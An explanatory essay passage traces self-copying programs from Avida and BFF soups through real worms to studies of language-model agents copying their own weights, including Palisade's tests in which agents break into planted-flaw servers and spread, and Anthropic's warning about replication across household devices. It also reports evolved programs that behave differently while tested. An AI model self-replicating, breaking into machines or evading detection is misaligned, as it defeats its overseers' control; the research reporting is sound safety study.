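Because evolution in Tierra and Avida levels off, neither system shows that selection among self-copying programs, left alone, keeps producing more capable ones. But parasites appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions, long before any plateau, so programs that exploit others can evolve without endless innovation. And if the plateau is caused by a simple environment, evolution may not level off in a large environment that people keep changing.

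Ray tried to provide such an environment by running Tierra across the internet, where conditions vary between machines. According to Standish, Ray's team got programs made of several cooperating parts to persist under mutation without reverting to the simpler form, but complexity had not grown.

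## Whether the first self-copying program needs an author

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand. Avida's designers also wrote theirs, because they assumed that chance would never produce one. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and one standard ancestor is 15 instructions long, so there are 26^15 possible programs of that length. A thousand processors, each testing a million random programs per second, would need about 50,000 years to find that ancestor.

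But other programs of the same length might also copy themselves. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 58 that could, or about one in 17 million. They counted a program only if its offspring could reproduce too. If P is the fraction of programs that can copy themselves and I is the information a copier needs, measured in instructions, then P = 26^(−I). Here I is 5.1, so finding a copier by chance is about as hard as guessing five particular instructions. Length matters much less. A billion random 30-instruction programs included 106 copiers.

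In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program with seven or eight instructions, instead of a sample. None of the 8 billion programs with seven instructions can copy itself, but 914 of the 209 billion with eight can.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) tested whether copiers that arise by chance can evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, they let 170 random copiers evolve for 1,000 generations, and all but about 3% more than doubled their fitness. The 15-instruction copiers also evolved rewarded logic functions more readily than the hand-written ancestor of that length, which did so in only one run out of ten. The first copier's copying method can matter, though. The 914 shortest copiers use two methods, and C G and colleagues found that only copiers using one of them evolved any logic functions.

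### A soup of random programs

In these searches, a human-designed test picked out the copiers. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead let random programs run and rewrite one another, with no ancestor and no fitness function. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each.

The programs use a language called BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Four move the two pointers left or right, two increase or decrease a byte by one, two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. All other bytes do nothing when executed. Code and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite itself.

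In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following:

1. Put the programs into random pairs.
2. Join each pair end to end, making 128 bytes.
3. Run the result from its first byte until it stops or the computer has read 8,192 bytes.
4. Cut it in the middle and return both halves to the soup, however they have changed.

Random mutation also changes bytes at a low rate. The number of programs is fixed, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others with copies of itself.

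Copiers are hard to recognize from their code, so the researchers looked for the effect of a takeover on the whole soup. They used a measure they call high-order entropy, which is the difference between two numbers. The first is the average information per byte, based only on how often each byte value occurs. The second is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, divided by the number of bytes in it. No general method can calculate that shortest length, so they used the soup's compressed size instead.

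In a random soup, the entropy calculated from byte frequencies and the compressed size are both about 8 bits per byte, so the difference is near zero. Suppose the soup contains only copies of one program whose 64 bytes are all different. Each byte value then occurs once in 64, which gives an entropy of 6 bits per byte. But a compressor can store the program once, so the compressed size is almost zero bits per byte and the difference is almost 6. The researchers counted a difference of at least 1 as a takeover.

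Each byte also carried a label recording when and where it entered the soup. When an instruction copies a byte, it copies the label too. A soup starts with about 8.4 million different labels. Without a takeover, the number gradually falls to about 3 million. In a takeover, it drops suddenly and a few labels predominate. Tracing the labels in one run led to a single program, where the first copier had appeared around epoch 2,355.

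The researchers ran each of four versions of the experiment 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one working copier | 128 | 22% |

Takeovers within 128 epochs were rare, so most copiers that took over were probably not in the soup at the start. Takeovers were just as common without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

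The last row shows how often a single self-copying program fails to spread. Half the time it is on the right of the pair, where the other program's code runs first and may destroy it. Like a better variant that starts as a single program, it is most likely to be lost while it has few copies.

### How one copier works

One copier from the BFF soup has a short copying loop at the start and the same instructions in reverse order at the end, with filler between them. When the computer runs it on the left of a pair, both pointers start at byte 0, and the loop repeats four steps:

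1. Move the writing pointer one place to the left. The first time, this takes it from byte 0 around to byte 127, the end of the other program.
2. Copy the byte at the reading pointer to the writing pointer's position.
3. Move the reading pointer one place to the right.
4. If the byte there is not zero, go back to step 1.

The loop copies byte 0 to byte 127, byte 1 to byte 126 and so on. After 64 passes, or about 256 executed instructions, it has replaced the other program with a reversed copy of the first. The reversed copy works because the program is a palindrome, which makes the copy identical to the original. The loop then copies the new program back over the old one, changing nothing, until the computer reaches its limit.

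A zero in the filler ends the loop at step 4, but the next instruction subtracts one from that byte, making it nonzero, and an outer loop restarts the copying. This tolerance for zeros matters because they can spread through a soup. In the run with the traced copier, the first family of copiers could not tolerate zeros, and a different family took over after a period when zeros were common.

The program has no information about its partner and overwrites whatever is there, including another copy of itself. So it competes without intelligence, as program A did, although nobody wrote it.

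### Languages that make copying easy or hard

The same researchers tried other languages, including a version of Forth in which a single one-byte instruction can copy itself into the other program. Self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs, and copiers of whole programs evolved from the one-byte copier. Here selection helped to build the more complete copier, because a cruder one was already multiplying.

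SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, had the opposite result. The instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. This is enough to write any program, including a copier, but the shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. In a variant they designed, 25 bytes were enough. In both versions, a hand-written copier often took over the soup when they added one. Otherwise, the soups remained almost completely random after billions of executions. The researchers think the length of the shortest copier is an important reason for this, but probably not the only one.

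Copiers had appeared without an ancestor in earlier systems too. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search. Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba also produced copiers, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute to random starting programs and mutation. In Coreworld (1990), where programs shared one memory and used up local supplies of energy as they ran, simple two-instruction copiers often took over. When the researchers added a more complex working copier, it failed to take over and eventually died out because its own copying introduced errors. A language can therefore make it easy for copiers to arise but hard for longer ones to last.

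### Arising and taking over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could detect copiers only after they had spread, so their experiments could not show how often copiers arose and disappeared. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that includes two of the 2024 researchers, developed a test for individual programs. They put a program in the left half of a pair, filled the right half with random bytes and ran the pair. They then moved the right half to the left, added new random bytes and ran the pair again, continuing until they had a chain of five runs. They compared the results of nine such chains and counted the program as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions agreed closely enough across them.

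With this test, the researchers found that the first copier in a soup appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so they had to test 5 million programs. They then generated programs at random, without interactions. When all byte values were equally likely, they needed about 29 million programs to find a copier, nearly six times as many as in the soup.

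The comparison reversed when they changed the mix of bytes. They measured the mix of bytes that soups write shortly before a takeover, and random programs with that mix produced a copier once in 1.7 million. With a simpler mix, in which each byte had an even chance of being an instruction, the rate was one in 450,000. Treating the value 64 as one of the instructions raised it to one in 94,000. In their version of BFF, bytes in the program set the pointers' starting positions, and a 64 makes it easier for the pointers to start exactly one program length apart.

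Adami and LaBar had found a similar effect in Avida. When they drew random instructions in the proportions found in their 58 copiers, the number of copiers per billion programs rose about 250-fold, to 14,495. The best byte mix in BFF produced an increase of about 300-fold.

Before a takeover, each interaction in the soup changed between 1% and 2% of bytes. Generating a completely new program each time changes many more, so Knierim and colleagues also tried keeping the same programs and replacing only some of their bytes at each step. The table shows how many programs they tested, on average, for each copier found.

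| Mix of new bytes | All bytes replaced | 1 in 50 replaced | 1 in 200 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 200 million | 950 million |
| Mix taken from soups | 1.7 million | 10 million | 35 million |
| Half instructions | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 7.9 million |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 520,000 | 1.9 million |

When bytes change at a rate like the soup's, mutation that makes every byte equally likely is much slower than interaction at finding copiers. Mutation becomes competitive only with a suitable mix of bytes, and the best mixes came from people who knew which bytes were instructions and how the pointers worked. The soup's mix shifts in a helpful direction without anyone applying that knowledge, so interaction does contribute to the search. But mutation with a simple change in the mix does at least as well, so interaction isn't a uniquely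 powerful way of finding copiers.

This revises the 2024 paper's explanation, but not its observation that copiers arise and take over without an author. The speeds in the two papers are hard to compare. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions take only about 38 epochs, yet takeovers within 128 epochs were rare in the 2024 paper. The papers used different versions of BFF, and copiers may be easier to find in the newer one. Some copiers that the new test detects may also die out before they spread.

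Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers have to be built up from smaller pieces that programs have already copied. They recorded each time an instruction sequence copied neighboring bytes that had not been copied together before. In some runs they limited how many layers of earlier combinations the resulting piece could contain, and in others they limited how many separate sources it could have. If an interaction went over the limit, the computer canceled it and restored both programs.

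Copiers still appeared when the limit on combining pieces was as low as two, only somewhat more slowly. They even appeared when the researchers banned copying and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. This was much slower, with a copier in 40% of runs after 50 million epochs. But the limits on combining pieces stopped copiers from taking over, probably because a new copier's first full copy brings together many bytes that had never traveled together, which the limits prevented.

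A self-copying program can arise from a program that mutates in isolation, but it can't spread unless it can write to other programs. Before the first copier exists, there is no selection among copiers, only a search among programs that leave no copies. How quickly that search finds a copier depends mostly on how many possible programs are copiers and how the search generates new programs.

### Copying and problem-solving in one program

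Evolved copiers do nothing useful for anyone. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they could also evolve to perform a task. The study divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs equally among 32 grids and ran them on a software simulation of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. Each grid had its own mathematical task, such as calculating 2n or n² + n for a given number n.

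Before a program could interact, the computer tested it on three numbers between 0 and 15. A program that gave three correct answers had a 100% chance of interacting, reduced by up to 30 percentage points if it calculated slowly. A program that failed had a 30% chance. Its partner was usually a neighbor on the same grid, but 5% of the time the computer chose one from the whole population. The computer joined the two programs, ran them for up to 512 instructions and then separated them. The system never copied programs, so a program that solved its task but couldn't copy itself gained no lasting advantage.

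Copying and task-solving both evolved from random bytes in runs of a million epochs. The first copiers to spread used a long chain of instructions that each wrote two bytes into the partner. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program, leaving no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers multiplied. Later copiers used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A working LDIR copier needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for solving the task, and the number of solved tasks rose after these copiers spread.

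The tasks sped up this change, but the shorter copiers also took over without tasks. These copiers withstand mutation better because only four of their bytes do the copying, so a random change to one byte has a one-in-eight chance of hitting one of those four. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a copying loop around another instruction that moves one byte at a time. Without tasks, that loop had not fully replaced the long chains after 10 million epochs.

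Because slow calculation was penalized, programs lost out by copying themselves during the test, when the computer discarded the copy. In some runs, programs evolved to skip the copying code during the test and run it during interactions. This required only a jump that depended on one memory location, which held the test number, usually nonzero, during the test and always held zero during an interaction. The behavior resembles that of the digital organisms that stopped copying themselves while a researcher was testing them.

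Without exchange between the grids, the programs solved only linear tasks such as 2n. They did better when 5% of interactions crossed between grids than when half did. Giving the whole population a single task did not help, even when the researchers rewarded close answers. Solutions to easier tasks served as steps toward harder ones, as simpler logic functions did in Avida.

Programs did worse at the tasks when they had to evolve their own way of copying. The researchers compared 2,000 of these runs with 2,000 in which the system made exact copies automatically, which left all 32 bytes for calculation. On tasks involving n², the average success rate was over 96% with automatic copying and about 50% to 60% when copying had to evolve. On tasks involving n³, success rates were 21% to 31% with automatic copying and 4% to 7% without it. Programs that evolved copying reached solutions by a wider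 range of routes, but supplying the copying is better for someone who only wants the answers.

### What people still designed

Nobody wrote the first self-copying program in these experiments, so such a program does not need an author, but people did write its environment. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the BFF soup uses a fixed interpreter, the program that reads the bytes and carries out their instructions. The evolving programs can rewrite one another but not the interpreter.

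The language already contains instructions that copy bytes, and the Z80 can copy a whole block with one instruction. The pairing rule supplies much of what else a self-copier needs. It puts another program directly next to each potential copier, with its first byte exactly one program length away, and it runs the programs again and again, whatever they did before. A program that fails or runs in an endless loop goes back into the soup.

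None of these rules specifies a copier, but the choice of rules can greatly change the odds that one appears. The failure of SUBLEQ soups shows that pairing alone is not enough to produce one. The experiments show that a designed environment can produce copiers nobody designed, but not that such an environment would arise without a designer.

### From 64 bytes to real software

If all byte values are equally likely, one random BFF program in 29 million is a copier, so finding one is slightly harder than guessing three particular bytes. Each additional byte that must be exactly right makes the search 256 times longer. If all 25 bytes of the short SUBLEQ copier had to be exactly right, a random search would need about 10^60 attempts. A copier that had to find its own file, get permission to write to another machine and start the copy there would probably need many more exact bytes than one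 in a BFF soup.

Ordinary computers also don't join random programs in pairs and run them. Operating systems normally prevent one program from writing into another's memory, and a program that crashes may never run again. The rates at which copiers arise in soups are therefore very weak evidence of how often one would arise by accident in real software.

Real software, however, already contains working code for copying files and starting programs, so an accidental change might need to supply only a small missing part. We can't learn how likely that is from soups that start with random bytes. Selection among existing copiers is easier to reproduce outside a soup.

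In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) ran self-copying programs as separate processes on an ordinary operating system. Each program trained a small neural network to write out the program's own code, then saved that code in a new file and ran it. Up to 16 programs could run at once, and a supervising program stopped the oldest to make room for a new one. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41, although no fitness function rewarded speed. But Schmidgall wrote the ancestor by hand and let only four numerical settings mutate, so the programs copied themselves faster but still used the same method.

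## Self-copying software on real networks

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows and made many of the computers it infected restart repeatedly. A week later, a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix, and was programmed to delete itself once 2004 began. But its search for new computers created enough traffic to disrupt many networks.

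Ecologists distinguish between competing by direct interference and competing by using up a shared resource. Welchia competed with Blaster in both ways. It deleted Blaster, and it reduced the supply of vulnerable computers by fixing the flaw that let both worms in. The fix also kept out further copies of Welchia.

In 2004, versions of the email worm Netsky removed two rivals, Mydoom and Bagle, and the programmers behind Netsky and Bagle insulted each other in messages hidden in the worms' code. The insults did not help either worm spread, but they were copied with the rest of the code, just as the author's name was copied with the fast copying loop.

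Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected home routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. It joined them into a botnet, a network of infected devices that one operator controls. Mirai also shut down competing malware on each device and blocked the routes other programs could use to get in. Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, targeted the same kinds of devices and blocked routes that Mirai used. It had no attack code, and it displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing the devices. Restarting a device removed either program, and whichever program infected it again first took control.

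Mining malware uses the processors of infected machines to earn cryptocurrency for its operator. Two miners on one machine slow each other down, so many of these programs carry a list of rivals to shut down.

None of these programs has intelligence in the sense used here. Welchia looked for one particular worm, and a miner stops any program on its list, whether or not that program is slowing it down. People worked out that there were rivals, how to recognize them and what removing them would gain. Worms without code for removing rivals could also compete if they used the same flaw and each closed it after getting in, as programs A and B did.

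### Why worms have hardly evolved by themselves

Worms copy themselves, and their environment favors some programs over others. *Taking the redpill* (2011), a paper on evolving programs in the machine code of ordinary PCs, points out that antivirus scanners keep malware under constant selection. The main thing worms lack is useful heritable variation.

Ordinary copying introduces almost no variation. Networks and disks check data for errors, and a network connection usually resends any piece that arrives damaged. The thousandth copy of a simple worm therefore normally has the same bytes as the first. Ray had to add copying errors to Tierra because computers copy so reliably.

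The few errors that get through usually break the program. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, report that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of the code. In systems built for digital evolution, such as Avida, anywhere from several percent to tens of percent of mutations leave the program working. They add that ideally 10% to 40% of mutations should be neutral for a population to keep evolving.

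Neutral mutations matter because a new ability may take several mutations, and the lineage has to survive while they accumulate. If 30% of mutations are harmless, a lineage has a 2.7% chance of surviving three in a row. If 0.5% are harmless, the chance is about one in 8 million.

Virus writers can make the copies of a virus differ. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of its code differently in each copy, and a metamorphic virus replaces its instructions with equivalent ones. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" because every copy behaves the same way, and they conclude that the copies don't differ in reproductive success. That holds against a scanner that monitors behavior, which will catch all the copies or none. A scanner that looks for particular byte patterns might catch some copies and miss others. But such a virus usually changes its appearance again when it next copies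 itself, so a copy that escapes detection doesn't pass on the appearance that protected it.

Some accidental variants did pass on their differences. One copy of CIH, a Windows virus, was damaged in code it did not need. It could still copy itself, and most scanners failed to recognize it. A bug in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language that documents can contain, and produced thousands of variants. Many could still spread because the original viruses contained code to continue after an error. A macro virus could survive as long as a single copying command remained intact, which made it much less brittle than machine code.

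These accidents come closer than anything else in the history of malware to meeting all three conditions without a person making the changes. Copies of a damaged virus inherited the damage, and damage that hid the virus from scanners would have improved its chances of surviving. But Iliopoulos and colleagues don't report how the variants' numbers changed afterward, and the accidents they describe made viruses harder to recognize without giving them a new way to spread.

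Programs have also combined by accident. The virus Pinfi infected the files of worms, which then carried it to new computers. Security products did not always recognize the infected worm, so the combination helped both survive.

Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could overcome brittleness by changing in larger pieces. Borrowing a whole working function from other software on the computer is much more likely to be harmless to the malware than altering bytes at random, and very occasionally it might help. They knew of failed attempts to write malware that evolves by itself, but no successful ones.

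Iliopoulos and colleagues also answered the objection that evolution needs too much time. In a long laboratory experiment, one strain of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance. They thought malware could go through that many generations in weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation about every minute.

Their confidence that complex abilities would follow is based partly on the Avida experiment with EQU, which depended on rewards for simpler functions. A real network may reward some small changes. For example, malware that acquires a user interface looks more like an ordinary application to a scanner. But the network may not reward every step toward a new way of entering a machine.

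### Selection among versions that people edit

Malware has changed greatly because people keep rewriting it. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a count of more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. As far as they knew, people wrote all of them. Mirai's author published its source code in 2016, and other people soon made their own versions.

Selection acts on these versions just as it acts on accidental ones. Suppose two versions of a worm each hold 10,000 devices, and restarts and repairs remove 20% of each version's devices every day. Each day, the first version gains 25% of the number of devices it holds, and the second gains 15%. After 30 days the first has about 43,200 devices and the second about 2,100, which raises the first version's share from 50% to 95%.

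Authors act as breeders when they choose which version to edit next, but between edits the copies are in the ecosystem setting. In the Price equation, the author's skill belongs in the transmission term, as does a language model's skill when it edits programs for a genetic algorithm. Without new edits, the population would soon stop adapting. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, and versions its authors had released were still infecting old computers a decade later.

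Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another, as when shrubs and then trees take over a field. Smith attributes the changes both to outside disturbances and to feedback from competing malware and antivirus software. Microsoft's restriction on automatically running macros was one such outside disturbance, and macro viruses declined after it, however well they had copied themselves before.

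### Language-model agents that copy themselves

A language model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and for a large model they can fill more than 100 gigabytes. An agent also needs a harness, ordinary software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Copying the agent requires transferring both to another computer and starting them there.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models for self-replication. It counted replication as successful if the running system created, without human help, a separate system that had the same functions and kept running.

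In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. They told each agent to copy itself and gave it the credentials for a second virtual computer with a suitable graphics processor. The agent had to work out which of its files mattered, transfer them, install missing software and start the copy. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software, so an agent that only followed the list would fail.

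Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, copying their own weights. The two best each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%.

Some agents shut down other processes that conflicted with their work. Mirai did this too, but a person had programmed it to, whereas these agents chose to while solving a problem. Stopping a conflicting process is routine when running a computer, so it doesn't indicate any wish to defeat a rival.

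The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured the skills separately. Its first set of tests, RepliBench (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, covers obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running for long periods. The five leading models tested succeeded at many components but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts was enough. An agent that succeeds at a task 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

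The institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. An agent can score well on separate tasks and still usually fail the whole sequence. With an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

### When the agent has to break in

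In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence, including breaking into the other computer. They built a web application with one easy flaw, left out the defenses a company would normally have, and stored login details where the flaw exposed them. They also told the agent which machine to attack and what to do once inside.

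The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and can't transfer their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows the results for the first target.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Working copies | Attempts | Refusals, not counted as attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
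| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 (33%) | 48 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 (19%) | 47 | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 (13%) | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 (81%) | 36 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 (6%) | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 (33%) | 36 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 | 47 | 3 |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, especially since people can train refusals out of an open-weight model. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in the table, 81%, but it was installing another model and never copied itself.

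Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started a saved copy of Qwen3.5-122B on a new virtual machine and directed it at a second target. It succeeded in 9% of attempts, and the rate in the next round was 6%. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented computer in Canada, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had planted a different flaw in each of the three targets. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and they stopped it after the third copy.

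Such a program could multiply even with a low success rate. Air and colleagues report that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. At one attempt per hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, and a 6% success rate would leave about 15 copies. But it would need 240 suitable targets as easy as the ones in the experiment. Few servers on the internet have a powerful enough graphics processor, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones the agent could enter would probably be the main bottleneck, though they did not test this.

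Jamieson O'Reilly, who specializes in testing computer defenses, considered the research valuable but compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the outcome might be much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine it encounters. It runs the model on machines it has already taken over, so the attacker pays nothing for additional infections. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* gives the results of 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. The researchers had given each machine at least one real vulnerability. In seven days, the worm copied itself to an average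 of 20.4 machines and went through as many as seven generations. It took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than an ordinary worm that repeats one prepared attack.

### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for the AI company Anthropic, wrote on October 12 that small models might be only months from copying themselves across cheap household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They argued that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, though its numbers might take days to double.

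They reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match that ability by the end of 2026. This forecast applies to real devices only if the simplified test is a good guide to them.

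In one experiment, researchers addressed the shortage of powerful processors by splitting a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. A copy of this kind would also have to take over 15 devices before it could run.

A separate experiment tested whether an AI agent could spread a model across a network. The researchers used a closed network of eight simulated devices and deliberately left out password protection, according to Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an article from a conservative outlet that opposes broad AI regulation. The agent found the devices, copied files to them and started a smaller model on each. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să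 se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that the smaller model reached all eight devices in four of five runs.

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, pointed out that the capable model doing this work ran on separate servers. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes the resulting objection that the experiments do not show self-replication. The objection is right about the spreading test as these accounts describe it, since the model that arrived on the devices was put there by a different model. But it doesn't refute the forecast, because Zhou and Freeman did not claim that a small model could already do everything itself.

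Other specialists disagreed about how much the experiments mattered. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the work technically interesting but suspected "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worried about a worm that could improvise ways to break into devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

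Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Botnets of cheap devices are not new. One called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices (Cybernews, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*). A worm that could set itself up on hardware its author had not prepared for would be new, though. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

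### Copying is only one of the three conditions

Experiments like these can establish that an agent copies itself without showing that a population of such agents would evolve. Evolution also requires heritable variation and differences in success.

| Case | Does it copy itself? | Do heritable differences arise during copying? | Do they affect success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia and Mirai | Yes | No, people wrote the new versions | Yes, between versions |
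| Damaged CIH and macro viruses | Yes | Yes, by accident | Probably, where scanners missed them |
| Agents tested by Pan and colleagues | Yes, with access supplied | Not tested | Not tested |
| RepliBench | Tested in parts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen models tested by Air and colleagues | Yes, with flaws planted | Copies differed, but inheritance was not tested | Not tested |
| Claude and GPT models in the same study | No, they copied Qwen | Not applicable | Not applicable |
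| Spreading test by Zhou and Freeman | No, one model spread another | Not tested | Not tested |

The copies that Qwen made differed, since agents set up the files and startup scripts in different ways. Air and colleagues mention this because it makes copies harder to detect. Such a difference would matter for evolution if the next copy kept it and spread faster or slower as a result. The researchers measured whether each copy worked but did not follow these differences through several generations.

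The experiment on three continents also limited what could vary. The agent passed on its original prompt and the same weights each time. In some other runs, agents downloaded the public version of the weights instead of copying those on the host machine. This is convenient, but it erases any change in the weights, because every copy starts from the published file.

A worm that plans a different attack for each machine, like the one Guan and colleagues built, doesn't automatically evolve. The same model with the same instructions will behave differently on different machines, but the next copy gains no advantage from a successful plan that stays behind on the old machine. If the worm saves the plan and passes it on, copies can come to carry different information, and selection can act on that difference.

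The Qwen models do show heritable differences of another sort. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B is another Qwen3.6-27B, and in this test it copied itself more reliably than the previous generation's 35-billion-parameter model, which always failed. If both were loose on a network of such targets, Qwen3.6-27B would gain share as program A did. But Alibaba's engineers created this difference, and Air and colleagues tested the models separately, not in competition. Selection among ready-made models could change how common each one is, but it would not produce new ones.

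The same would apply to a scenario Anthropic raised. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company as suggesting that a realistic worst case might involve a swarm of different models that replicate in various ways. Such a swarm would have heritable variation from the start, and the versions best suited to the available machines would tend to spread. After that, further change would require people to introduce new versions or the agents to make changes themselves.

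### How a model could weaken the brittleness barrier

Unlike an ordinary worm, a language-model agent can try to repair a damaged copy of itself by running it, reading the error message, fixing the code and trying again. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested had to do something similar when software was missing. The ability to repair copies reduces the share of changes that are lethal.

In the earlier example of an 80-instruction program with a 1% error rate per instruction, 45% of copies worked. If a parent could repair nine in ten of the broken ones, about 94% would work. The program would then need to write about 1.06 copies per round to replace itself, instead of 2.2.

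Repair can also prevent evolution. If the parent restores the original code, the copy works but the change is lost. New variants accumulate only if the repair makes the copy work while keeping some of the change, for example by adapting the surrounding code to fit it. Damage to the repairing agent can stop it from making repairs, much as changes to von Neumann's constructor stopped his machine from reproducing properly. A parent that checks its copy from outside can fix such damage, but a copy already on its own may not be able to.

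Rewriting could matter more than repair, because a model can make several changes at once that are useful only together. Worm authors have always made such changes, but an agent that could edit its own harness could make them itself, and so could its copies. None of the replication tests described here showed an agent improving its own copying in this way and passing the improvement on.

Informed changes would also reduce the number of generations evolution needs, which matters because these agents copy themselves slowly. The 31,500 generations the bacteria needed would take 1.8 to 3.6 years at 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and 86 years at one generation per day. A language-model replicator would therefore struggle to adapt by the route Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined for small, fast malware, and would depend much more on the quality of its edits.

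Parts of an agent also tolerate changes better than machine code does. People routinely round a model's weights so it fits on a smaller computer, usually with only a modest loss of ability. A rounded version takes less time to transfer and can run on more machines, so it might leave more copies even if it is slightly less capable. If each copy passed on the rounded weights, that difference would be heritable.

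Plain text is even easier to change. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents, such as those built with OpenClaw, whose character and instructions are stored in text files of roughly 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy these files to another computer and start a second agent there without moving any model weights. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, at 119 gigabytes, are more than two million times as large as the text files. A language model can usually understand instructions with a missing word or a rewritten sentence, so the agent would still work after most edits to its files. It could also record what had worked and pass the notes to its copies.

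These agents could therefore meet the condition of heritable variation much more easily than worms do. They would need access to a language model, and if a company provided the model, that company could cut off their access.

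## What changes when software can act on the physical world

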